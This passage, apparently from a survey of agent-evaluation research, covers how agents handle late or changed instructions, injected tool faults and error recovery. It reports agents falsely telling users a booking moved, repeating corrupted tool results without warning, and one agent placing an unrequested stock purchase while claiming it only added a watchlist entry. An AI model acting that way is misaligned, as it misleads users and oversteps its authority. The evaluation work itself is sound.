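The passenger who adds "before 6 pm" mid-task may have forgotten to mention it earlier, or may have just received a dinner invitation. The agent has the same work to do in both cases, but asking earlier could have avoided the problem only in the first.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied late information only. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lack something the agent needs, such as the output format or the location of the data. The harness supplied the missing piece in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run, based on the average length of runs with complete instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had everything from the start or never received the missing piece. Each model made three attempts, and a task counted as solved if at least one succeeded. These are the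 results for two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (tool use) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair):

| Tasks solved (%) | From the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, missing goal | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, missing input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, missing goal | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, missing input | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

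On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value by the midpoint. In Gulati and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro results, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This contradicts their claim that any information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. The clearest case of late information doing worse than none was on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate fell from 33% to 25%, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

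The steep fall on MCP-Atlas may also come from its short runs. Tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action, and the 90% point leaves one or two. In one task, every model had already finished in the wrong format by the 90% point. The third benchmark, a set of office tasks, was too hard to be very informative, since agents solved at most 29% of any category even with complete instructions.

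Agents could avoid receiving information late by asking for it early, but they rarely did. In 100 further runs per model, the agents had a tool for asking the user questions, and their instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 23% of runs, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never used it.

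Huang and colleagues separate late information from changed information. In their "disclosure" scenarios, a hidden requirement is revealed while the goal and the tests stay the same. In "goal revision" scenarios, both the goal and the tests change. Thirteen of the 17 systems scored zero on disclosure, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.2%.

### Separating the new goal from the finished work

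When the instruction changes mid-run, the agent must work out the current request and deal with what it has already done. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the first problem by making every change before the agent acts. Its main test has 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries. The user either states the final task directly or arrives at it through a conversation, replacing some details and withdrawing others. The final task and the answer key are the same in both versions.

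The eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when the user stated them directly, 29% to 45% after a conversation with few changes, and 18% to 26% after one with many changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop. The average score was 0.78 for the direct version, 0.73 for a control conversation with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.47 for the conversation with changes.

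In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model an accurate list of the current requirements but left the old conversation in its input. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below 0.78. Models therefore make mistakes even when they are told exactly what the user now wants, probably because the outdated text still influences them.

Models can also go wrong when an update arrives while they are still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed mathematics and programming problems partway through a model's reasoning, and late updates lowered performance by up to 60%. In one type of failure, which they call *self-doubt*, the model does worse as it tries to take in the new information. The models didn't have bookings or files to repair in either study, so some of a live agent's failures after an interruption may not come from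 the difficulty of undoing finished work.

### Suspending a task and returning to it

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, test inserted tasks with agents that navigate simulated buildings. If *A* is a sequence of *m* steps and the user inserts task *B* after step *k*, the agent should carry out

*A*[1:*k*] → *B* → *A*[*k*+1:*m*].

The agent finishes its current step, does *B*, and then resumes *A* at the next unfinished step, starting from wherever it now is. The user may interrupt *A* twice, or interrupt *B* with a third task, *C*. If *C* interrupts *B*, the agent has to finish *C*, then *B*, then *A*.

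Liu and colleagues report results for the first step of an inserted task and the first step after a return separately from the overall average. In one set of tasks with a single interruption, a navigation model called MTU3D reached its target in 52.8% of all steps, 47.4% of first steps of an inserted task and 61.1% of first steps after a return. The higher rate after a return doesn't show that returning is easy, because those steps have different targets and Liu and colleagues report no uninterrupted run of the same sequence.

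The harness also repeats the next instruction when the agent returns, so the agent doesn't need to remember that it has unfinished work. In the flight example, the passenger would have to write "now please move my flight" after getting the receipt. Leaving out that reminder would test whether the agent goes back to the unfinished work by itself. Interruptions come only between steps, so the agent never has to suspend something half-done, such as a booking it has paid for but not yet moved.

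### Scheduled messages

Other people and services can also send messages that change what the agent should do. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with email, a calendar and other apps. An event can occur at a set time, at a set delay after another event, or when a condition is met. For example, the simulation can cancel a taxi only if the agent has booked one. The experimenter chooses which events trigger a notification, which the harness adds to the agent's input at the start of its next step. Without a notification, the agent finds out about a new email only by checking the inbox, so the same event can be an announced change or a silent one.

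In one task, the user plans to view a flat with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The friend has no authority to instruct the agent, but the user has approved this change in advance. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 40.4% of tasks that, like this one, required adapting to a change, and 69.2% of tasks that only required a long series of actions. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure the effect of the change.

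The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message sent at a fixed time partly tests the model's speed. A page that changes on a timer has the same problem. On tasks with deadlines, the same GPT-5 model scored 0% when the clock ran during generation and 34.4% when generating text took no simulated time. Sending the message when a condition is met, instead of at a fixed time, avoids this.

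*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) criticises both methods for deciding in advance when and how the user will change their mind. Real users may change their minds because of what the agent does, and mention only part of the change unless asked. Letting the change depend on the conversation is more realistic, but each agent then faces a different change, which makes the agents' scores harder to compare.

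### Scoring when the correct answer moves

When a request changes mid-task, changing the answer key to match isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the new task may be easier or harder than the old one. Suppose an agent completes 80% of requests to move a flight to Sunday, but only 50% when the passenger switches to Monday midway. If Monday's flights are nearly full, the agent might have completed only 55% of Monday requests from the start. The switch would account for five of the 30 points lost, and the harder task for the other 25. If Monday were easier than Sunday, the same comparison could hide a loss caused by the switch.

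The experimenter therefore needs a third run, in which the agent has the final request from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues include one, as do Gulati and colleagues in their tests of information that arrives late. InterruptBench keeps the answer key fixed but lacks this run. Huang and colleagues score the unchanged continuation against the old requirements and the changed one against the new, so when the goal itself changes, the difference between the two scores partly reflects how hard the new task is.

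Even the third run is an imperfect match, because an agent interrupted midway has used some of its allowed steps and may have done work it can reuse, such as looking up the booking. Giving both agents the same number of steps after they receive the final request corrects for the used steps but not for the reusable work.

If the passenger cancels the whole request before the agent has changed anything, the correct final booking is the original one, so an agent that crashed at the start would pass. A cancellation is a useful test only if the agent has already done something it needs to undo, or if the scorer also checks that the agent stopped and told the passenger it had.

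## Whether the agent could have noticed and repaired the fault

After an injected run, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. The harness gave the agent a false value.
2. The agent used the value as if it were true.
3. Evidence against the value existed.
4. Therefore the agent ignored the evidence.

The existence of evidence of a fault doesn't show that the agent could have noticed it, because the evidence may have been in a database that the agent never read. The evidence must also have reached the agent before the agent used the faulty value.

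Suppose the agent tries to move the passenger's return flight to Sunday. The harness blocks the update but returns a success message, so the booking stays on Friday. In one run, the agent looks up the booking, sees Friday, and still tells the passenger that the flight has moved. In another, it tells the passenger before looking up the booking. In a third, it never looks. The agent makes the same false statement after the same fault in all three runs, but it disregards evidence it already had only in the first.

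### Defining the evidence and its timing

The definitions in *SSCBench* let an experimenter check the missing premise in each run. An observation is *counterevidence* to an injected claim only if it meets five conditions, shown here for the false claim that the flight has moved:

- *Authority*: the source is at least as authoritative as the one that carried the false claim. The airline's booking record qualifies, but the agent's own guess doesn't.
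- *Entity*: the observation concerns the same booking.
- *Scope*: it concerns the right moment. A lookup from before the attempted change also shows Friday, but it refutes nothing.
- *Independence*: the experimenter hasn't altered the source to agree with the false claim.
- *Sufficiency*: together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, the observation is enough to contradict the claim. Facts known only to the experimenter don't count.

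A *dependent use* is a message or tool call whose content depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. Looking up the fact does not count as a dependent use. *Adoption* means at least one dependent use treats the false claim, or something derived from it, as true.

Let *T*ᴇ be the step at which the counterevidence is complete in the transcript, and *T*ₛ the step of the first dependent use after the fault. The evidence is

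- early if *T*ᴇ < *T*ₛ,
- late if *T*ₛ < *T*ᴇ < ∞,
- absent if *T*ᴇ = ∞, which means that it never reached the agent during the run.

Only runs with early evidence can show that an agent adopted a false claim despite having evidence against it. *T*ₛ includes correct uses, so the same classification also applies to agents that resisted the fault.

A case enters the benchmark only if early evidence is possible. The researchers had to produce a *witness*, a legal continuation of the faulted run in which the evidence arrives in time. If *h* is everything up to the delivery of the fault and *ρ* is the continuation, the rule is

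∃*ρ* such that *T*ᴇ(*h*‖*ρ*) < *T*ₛ(*h*‖*ρ*) < ∞,

where ‖ joins the two parts. The fault stays in place throughout *ρ*, and the continuation may use only the tools, permissions and identifiers available to the agent. A clean run can't serve as a witness, because it doesn't contain the fault. The luggage test, in which only one tool could look up the allowance, would fail this rule. If the researchers found no witness, they treated the case as unresolved, not as proof that the evidence was out of reach.

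### Four faults and 1,191 runs

The study used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline from the τ-bench benchmark. It had 120 cases, 30 for each of four *fault operators* (ways of making a fault). It tested five models, running each on a faulted case only if the model had first solved the same task without the fault. Including repetitions, there were 1,191 runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. The table covers each model's first run of each case.

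| False claim | What refutes it | Evidence arrived early | Agent adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier return date | The outbound date in the same result, since nobody can return before leaving | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same result, once the agent knows which type it belongs to | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record, once the agent has linked it to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
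| Success for an update that never happened | A later reading of the reservation | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption figure for ordered items leaves out control cases.)

The suppressed update shows how much the timing matters. Combining the results for the five models gives this breakdown:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
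| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false success in 101 runs (72%). In 84 of these, the agent had only the success message to go on when it first used the claim. The other 17 support the claim that an agent disregarded evidence, and they should be compared with the 57 runs in which the evidence came early, which gives a rate of 30%.

The overall rate also combines models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false claim of success in all 30 of its runs, but it never saw the unchanged reservation, so these runs don't show how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the claim in one. DeepSeek Flash accounted for at least 13 of the 17 runs that adopted the claim despite early evidence.

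These figures don't measure the causal effect of seeing the evidence, because the agents themselves decided whether to look. A model that checks more often may also be better at handling what it finds. In a separate paired test, the researchers made the reservation record agree with the false success. Adoption rose from 47 to all 56 runs, which suggests that the contradiction had prevented it in the other nine.

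The interface's design can determine whether an agent sees the evidence. In another paired test, with 115 runs in each condition, the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation. With the cue, agents reread the reservation in 61 runs, saw the evidence before the first use in 54, and adopted the false success in 76. Without it, they reread the reservation in 18 runs, but never before the first use, and adopted the false success in all 115. An experimenter who had built the interface without the cue would have reported 100% adoption, but none of the runs would have tested whether agents disregard evidence.

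Timing has to be established separately for every run, because repeating a run can change its category. This happened in 11 of the 89 combinations of model and case that were run more than once. Automated judges are not yet reliable enough to establish timing. The best one tested found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false claim in only 51% of the runs where the agent adopted it.

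### Whether the agent should have looked

One objection is that a good agent looks for evidence. The admission rule guarantees that the agent could have found the evidence in time, so the agent is to blame if it didn't. Philosophers have made related arguments about people. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* argues, against the orthodox view, that epistemic norms cover gathering evidence as well as how beliefs should relate to the evidence one has. *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) builds on the idea that evidence a person should have had can undermine the justification for a belief.

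The objection is partly right, since an agent can be negligent if it tells a passenger that a flight has moved without checking. But the admission rule shows only that the agent could have checked, not that the task required it to. According to the tool's description in SSCBench, a success message means the update has been committed, so an agent that relies on the message is using the tool as documented. Rereading every record after every write would also take extra calls, and in normal operation it would nearly always confirm the message.

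Experimenters should specify in advance what the agent has to check if they want to blame it for not looking. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions such as refunds. It lists the facts each action requires and counts the action as supported only if the agent has established all of them beforehand. Before refunding a charge, for example, the agent has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and can be refunded. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count.

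Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. In tasks that called for a single action, agents acted before completing the checks in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. When they completed the checks first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. This suggests that the main problem in these tasks was incomplete checking. However, the agents couldn't see the lists of required checks, so the test is fair only if they could infer the requirements from the task and the tools.

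An agent may also look for a record, fail to find it and act anyway. When Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, three of the combinations still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting. Making the record unavailable reduced the share of runs with an action by 37 to 45 percentage points, while changing a record to contradict the action reduced it by 55 to 70 points.

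An agent may be at fault for not looking at evidence, but saying it ignored the evidence suggests the wrong remedy. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Some answered after seeing only short extracts in the search results, without opening any document. Roh and Han added a harness rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one document. On questions where the agent would otherwise have opened none, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points with the same model.

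The two failures, insufficient reading and an error after reading a relevant passage, also tend to occur separately. Only 11% to 13% of the wrong answers showed both. The models tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, were older, but Soni found a similar pattern in newer ones. In ToolFailBench, 17 of the 19 models skipped a needed tool call in 12% to 29% of tasks and ignored the returned result in fewer than 6%.

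### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

Agents, like people, can also fail after they have received the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in which participants followed wrong automated advice even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong.

Agents can fail to diagnose a fault because they can't work out what the evidence implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated networks of 20 genes, each with a hidden fault to diagnose by experiment. Finding the fault was the agents' task, so the study doesn't test whether they notice an unexpected one. In 91% of the sessions where the available experiments could distinguish the true cause from a rival, agents ran at least one such experiment before their diagnosis. Only 30% of the diagnoses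 in those sessions were correct.

Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the complete record of a session and the two competing causes. When the record also listed the result to expect from each experiment under each cause, the models chose the right cause in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, they chose correctly in 51% to 74%. The models could find the decisive result, but often couldn't tell which cause it supported.

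SSCBench's sufficiency condition requires the evidence to contradict the claim, but it does not require that the model be able to see the contradiction. In the 149 runs with a false return date, the agent had to compare two dates in the same result to see the contradiction. The timing shows that the agent had the evidence, but not whether it failed to compare the dates or compared them and continued anyway.

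Other agents notice a conflict and still repeat the false value. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted what 14 models received from web searches, a code-running tool and a second model that summarised documents. In the code tasks, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the false result. They mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs. Across all the models' search and code runs in which they adopted a false result, only 4.2% of the final answers warned the user.

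Yang and colleagues define adoption as the share of runs with false tool content in which the model uses that content in its final answer. Their *override rate* counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. For plausible false search results, adoption averaged 68.0% and the override rate 56.4%. The override rate shows that models give up correct answers they could have given without the tool. But SSCBench doesn't count a model's own knowledge as counterevidence, so a high override rate doesn't show that the agent had received any evidence against the false result.

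An agent may also stop endorsing a false success later in the run. In SSCBench's suppressed-update cases, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had done so by the end, while 14 of the 17 that saw it early and adopted the claim anyway still endorsed it. Withdrawing the claim doesn't necessarily repair the fault, though. The passenger's flight is still on Friday until the agent submits the change again, which may no longer be possible.

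### Whether a repair existed

An agent may leave an error in place because it missed a possible repair or because no repair was possible. Dokme and colleagues separated these cases for errors that agents had made themselves. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at customer-service tasks, scripted sequences of requests, and tasks in simulated personal apps. Because the errors were not injected, the researchers had to locate them afterwards. A program replayed every attempt and flagged changes that departed from the reference solution. An AI model then picked out doubtful cases for individual review.

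The result was 129 *checkpoints*, each consisting of the history and the saved state immediately after one error. Only 27 of them had an individual review, so some of the others may be valid alternatives to the reference solution. Before testing any agent on the checkpoints, the researchers gave each one a fixability label:

| Label | Checkpoints | How the researchers established it | What it leaves open |
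|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated fix | 57 | They executed permitted actions from the checkpoint that corrected the error | Whether the agent has the information to find the fix, and whether it can still finish the task |
| Proven impossible | 15 | They showed from the environment's code that no available operation can produce the required state | Whether a partial remedy would satisfy the user |
| Unknown | 57 | They established neither | Whether a fix exists |

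SSCBench's witness shows that the agent could have noticed the fault in time, and an executed repair shows that the fault could have been undone. For an injected fault, a trial run with a known solution, like those in Incident-Arena, provides the same kind of evidence.

In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp to a list of stocks to watch. The agent had no tool for this at the time, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had added the stock to the list. The reference solution contains no such order. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but can't delete it, and the order counter only goes up, so no action can restore the original records. The proof therefore depends on defining a repair as restoring the records exactly, though most users would probably be satisfied with a cancelled order.

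The labels make a large difference to the scores. With detailed guidance on how to repair the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 20 of the 75 checkpoints it attempted, or 27%. All 20 were among the 37 with a demonstrated fix, where its rate was 54%. In no run did any model correct an error that had been proven impossible to fix, and the models corrected errors at only four of the 57 unknown checkpoints. The rest may still be fixable, since the label describes only what the researchers had established.

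The same ambiguity affects tasks without a planted or inherited error. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had legitimately passed, all of which scored zero on the leaderboard. Seventy-eight qualified as genuine unsolved tasks, 14 had a broken reference solution, and 21 had no certified evidence that they could be solved. The other 12 had technical limits or could be passed only by an exploit.

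A demonstrated fix for the error also doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish the task. Of the 18 customer-service checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, only four had a demonstrated route to full recovery. With guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol then fully recovered from 13 of the 18, so full recovery was possible in at least nine of the 14 checkpoints where no route had been demonstrated.

An error may also quickly become impossible to repair. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the scripted runs step by step. In nine, the faulty action itself made correction impossible. In 14, correction was still possible at the end of the run, and in the other seven they couldn't tell.

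### Four levels of help

Twelve models continued from the checkpoints with four levels of help, producing 5,760 continuations. The two OpenAI models that ran through the company's API were not run on the personal-app tasks. A *complete recovery* required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error and follow the service's rules.

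| Help | What the agent received | Errors corrected, of 1,437 | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The ordinary history | 28 | 22 |
| Notice | "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." | 33 | 27 |
| Location | The notice, plus the faulty action | 33 | 24 |
| Repair plan | A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | 151 | 72 |

The notice doesn't give the error's position, so the agent still has to search its history. Neither the notice nor the location helped much overall, which suggests that neither being unaware of the error nor being unable to find it can alone explain the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was an exception, and its corrections in the customer-service tasks rose from 9 to 11, 14 and then 16 of the 38 errors as the help increased. The hints in OS-RecoveryEval, by contrast, more than doubled recoveries.

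The repair plan had a much larger effect, but it adds information about what the faulty action changed, how to undo it where a verified method exists, and when to involve the user. The results therefore don't show whether agents failed to understand the error or lacked a way to repair it. Adding a level that explained the error without suggesting a repair would help distinguish these possibilities.

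Dokme and colleagues tested giving agents more help on 18 of the scripted checkpoints, using ten models. With the plan, agents corrected the error in 48 of 180 runs. When the plan also listed the exact calls to make, they corrected it in 74, still fewer than half. In a third condition, the harness corrected the error before handing over. Agents then completed the task in 83 of 180 runs, and in 20 runs they undid the correction at least once. The same models completed the same tasks from a clean start in only 64 of 180 runs, so task difficulty probably explains many of the incomplete recoveries.

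An agent can finish the task without repairing the error. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. In some of those 40, the agent had paid someone twice and never recovered the second payment.

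## Choosing when the fault enters the run

A false flight date does little harm if the agent searches again before booking, but a lot of harm if it enters just before the agent pays. An experimenter therefore needs a rule for when to inject the fault, and it is best to set that rule before the runs begin. Anyone who chooses afterwards can favour the moments that gave the expected result.

### Six rules

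| Rule | Example in the flight task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | At step 5 | Agents do different things at step 5 |
| Fraction of the run | Halfway through | Nobody knows a run's length until it ends |
| *k*-th call to a tool | At the second flight search | The agent may search only once |
| State condition | Just after the agent first reads the booking | The harness has to recognise the state |
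| Random draw | At any call, with a probability of 10% | Longer runs meet more faults |
| Position in the task's dependencies | On the result that determines which flight the agent books | Someone has to work out what depends on what |

To inject a fault halfway through a run, the experimenter has to estimate the run's length from something like an earlier clean run or the number of user messages. Kraishan used half the number of user turns, with a median of five turns per task. The faults entered at a median of step 3, although the reference solutions had a median of seven calls, and 42.1% of the faults entered at step 1 or 2. The rule was meant to place faults in the middle of the run, but it mostly placed them in the first half.

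Under the same rule, missing tools and renamed parameters could not be injected until the agent called a particular tool, so they entered at a median of step 5, compared with step 2 for timeouts and corrupted values. This delay alone probably doesn't explain why agents recovered so rarely from a missing tool, since renamed parameters entered equally late and barely lowered recovery.

With a random draw, the number of faults depends on the length of the run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives every eligible tool step the same probability *λ* of a fault, from 0 to 0.5. If the draws are independent, a run with *n* eligible steps meets at least one fault with probability

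1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a probability *λ* = 0.1 of receiving a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 27% in a three-step run and 65% in a ten-step run. An agent that checks its work with extra calls therefore faces more faults, on average, than one that doesn't.

A state condition can refer to anything the harness can observe. For example, the software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can select a fault by the phase of the work, the acting agent or the message channel. Under any of the six rules, the harness should also log where the fault actually entered. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that writes each fault's type and location to a separate record as it injects the fault.

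### Step 5 in two runs

Here two invented agents each take ten steps to move the passenger's return flight to Sunday.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Reads the booking** | Reads the airline's policy on changes |
| 2 | Searches for Sunday flights | Looks up the passenger's profile |
| 3 | Checks the seats on flight 418 | Checks for other open requests |
| 4 | Checks the change fee | Checks the change fee |
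| 5 | Moves the booking | **Reads the booking** |
| 6 | Reads the booking back | Searches for Sunday flights |
| 7 | Checks the outbound flight | Checks the seats on flight 418 |
| 8 | Looks up the passenger's email address | Moves the booking |
| 9 | Sends the confirmation | Reads the booking back |
| 10 | Adds a note to the passenger's file | Sends the confirmation |

If a timeout is injected at step 5 of each run, Agent A may be changing a booking at that point while Agent B is looking something up. A then has to find out whether the change went through, but B can simply repeat the lookup. If A recovers less often, the experimenter can't tell whether A is worse at handling timeouts or faced a harder one.

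The rule "just after the agent first reads the booking" places the fault after step 1 for A and after step 5 for B. This is the same point in the task, since both agents know the current booking and neither has changed anything. The word "first" is needed because both agents read the booking again after moving it. The two situations still differ, since A has nine steps left and B has five.

### What else changes when a fault comes later

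If a harness stops every run after a fixed number of calls, moving a fault later also leaves the agent fewer calls to repair it. Kraishan's harness stopped runs after 15 calls, so a fault at step 12 would leave only three calls for a repair, compared with 13 for a fault at step 2. Allowing the same number of calls after the fault, wherever it enters, removes this difference.

It doesn't remove the other differences between early and late faults. By step 12 the agent may have paid a fee or sent a confirmation, so an error can do more damage. The transcript is also longer, and the reading that would expose the fault may be far back in it or no longer in it. Varying takeover depth also mixes similar causes, although the error stays at the same step and only the handover moves.

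The timing of a fault determines which runs it can enter, since a fault at step 12 can enter only runs that last that long. This can bias the measured severity of late faults. They look milder than they are if the agent has already crashed or given up in its worst runs, and worse if the easy tasks have already finished, leaving only the harder ones.

### Runs that the fault never reaches

A rule can also pick a point that the run never reaches. *ProFIPy* (2020), which injects faults into ordinary software, avoids this by first running the program once without a fault. It logs which possible injection points the program reaches and drops the rest from the plan. A single fault-free run is less reliable for planning faults in an agent, because the agent may take different steps next time.

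Experimenters often drop the untriggered runs afterwards, but this can bias a comparison, because the agent's own behaviour determines which runs remain.

Suppose two agents each attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and the fault enters at the second flight search. When it occurs, both agents recover in 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. The first agent always searches twice, so the fault enters all 100 of its runs and it recovers in 60% of them. The second agent searches twice only on hard tasks, so the fault enters 50 of its runs and it recovers in 40% of them. If only runs with the fault are counted, the second agent appears 20 points worse, although both handle the fault equally well. If all runs are counted and the second agent completes every easy task, it scores 70% and appears better.

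Branching avoids much of this problem:

1. Let the agent work without a fault until it makes the call that the rule has picked.
2. Before returning the result, save the transcript and the world state.
3. Continue from there several times with the true result and several times with the false one.
4. Compare the two sets of continuations at each saved point, then average over the points.

The fault now reaches the agent in every faulted continuation, and the clean continuations come from the same runs. Huang and colleagues' coding benchmark branches runs similarly, but with only one continuation of each kind. The average still covers only the runs that reached the injection point, so the experimenter should also report how many didn't. Branching also doesn't make two agents' saved points equally difficult. To compare agents, the experimenter can limit the comparison to tasks in which both reached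 the point, or start both from one shared history, though at least one of them would not have written that history.

### Is the middle or the end more dangerous?

Two experiments on timing had different results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to customer-service, delivery and search tasks. A language model rewrote user messages or tool results, for example by making a tool fail, removing data or inserting false facts, but had to keep the task solvable. The researchers first tuned this model's instructions to make a strong reference agent fail as often as possible, then used the same instructions for every agent.

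In one test, Wang and colleagues restricted the noise to the early, middle or late stage of a run. For most of the models tested, noise in the middle lowered performance the most. They suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle act confidently on what they have gathered and mistake the noise for reliable information. They did not test this explanation. The paper shows the results only as graphs and doesn't define where each stage begins and ends. The content of the noise also depends on the stage, because the noise is a rewrite of whatever message or result occurs there. If the lookups that decide the task tend to come in the middle, noise there would do the most harm even if agents were equally cautious throughout.

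Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that errors at the end of a solution did the most harm. They took correct written solutions to school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, changed one number slightly, and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from the error. On four-step problems, the model's normal accuracy of 95.75% fell by 14.64 percentage points after an error in step 2, 29.56 after one in step 3, and 51.69 after one in step 4. The paper also introduces ASCoT, a correction method that checks late steps more strictly.

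The researchers also replaced arithmetic operators with their opposites, such as plus with minus. Doing this in step 2 lowered the score by 17.91 points in three-step solutions and by 43.97 points in two-step solutions, where step 2 is the last. The two groups contain different problems, but the comparison suggests that the number of steps left matters more than the step number. An error in the last step leaves almost no room for correction, because a model that has just read that 90 + 30 = 115 only has to state the answer.

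The evidence on numeric errors is less secure because the paper's appendix gives different figures. The drops there are nearly the same for steps 2, 3 and 4, at 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For changed operators, the appendix also reports more harm from later errors.

Both findings could hold, because the tests differ. In the mathematics test, the error is in the model's own reasoning and no new information arrives afterwards. In AgentNoiseBench, the fault comes from outside the model, and the agent may be able to call another tool. Late noise may also arrive after the agent has everything it needs, whereas the last step of a calculation always determines the answer.

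Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the chance of correction matters. They dropped one message between cooperating agents at one of three places: the request for work, the result coming back from a tool, or the handover of the collected evidence. They compared only cases in which the clean run succeeded and the fault took effect at all three places, so every position had the same tasks. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on administrative web tasks:

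| Success after losing (%) | Request | Tool result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a single chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Chain plus a second route for the evidence | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

The latest fault did the most harm in one arrangement and the least in the other. Agents could often recover from a lost tool result by looking again. Of 110 runs without the second route, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no later table, and all of them failed. A result such as "late faults are worse" therefore needs a description of what the agent could still look up, repeat or undo.

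### Working backwards from a success

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the positions themselves. *Lineage-driven fault injection*, a method from distributed systems, derives them from a successful run. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe adapting it for Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. The software records everything that contributed to a successful outcome, expresses this as a logical formula, and solves the formula for sets of faults that would break every known route to success. It then injects one of these sets, and if the request fails, the test has found a weakness. If the request still succeeds, the system must have used another route, which the software adds to the formula before trying again.

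Suppose an agent correctly confirms the Sunday flight after using the search results (*S*) and either the reply to the change (*R*) or a later reading of the booking (*B*). Success then requires

*S* ∧ (*R* ∨ *B*),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The smallest sets of faults that prevent it are *S* alone, and *R* together with *B*. Corrupting only *R* would be a weaker test, because *B* still supports the right answer. If *S* fails but the agent finds the flight in a timetable (*T*), the formula becomes (*S* ∨ *T*) ∧ (*R* ∨ *B*). The smallest sets are then *S* with *T*, and *R* with *B*, so the next test can break either pair.

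One important Netflix request loads the app and its first list of videos. Testing every combination of faults in it would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method covered the request in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which occurred only when faults were combined. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) also lists finding such combinations as an advantage over choosing faults at random.

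Jarmak recommends the same reasoning for placing faults in coding-agent systems, where faults are often most revealing around a write. The method is harder to apply to agents, though. They take different routes on different runs, so a single failure may be chance. Alvaro and colleagues injected each fault into several requests and counted a weakness only if more than 75% of them failed, and an agent experiment would need a similar rule. Breaking every route may also leave the agent with no way to find out what happened. If both *R* and *B* falsely report success, the agent can't know that the flight hasn't been changed. If both return errors, the agent should tell the passenger that the change is unconfirmed, and the scoring has to count that response as correct.

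### Finding states where the agent often goes wrong

Bu and colleagues select states by the agent's own behaviour. Their method RoTS, which generates training data for desktop agents, samples several possible next actions at each state of a successful run. A second model marks each action as right or wrong, and *r*ᵢ is the share marked right at state *i*. The *fragility score* is

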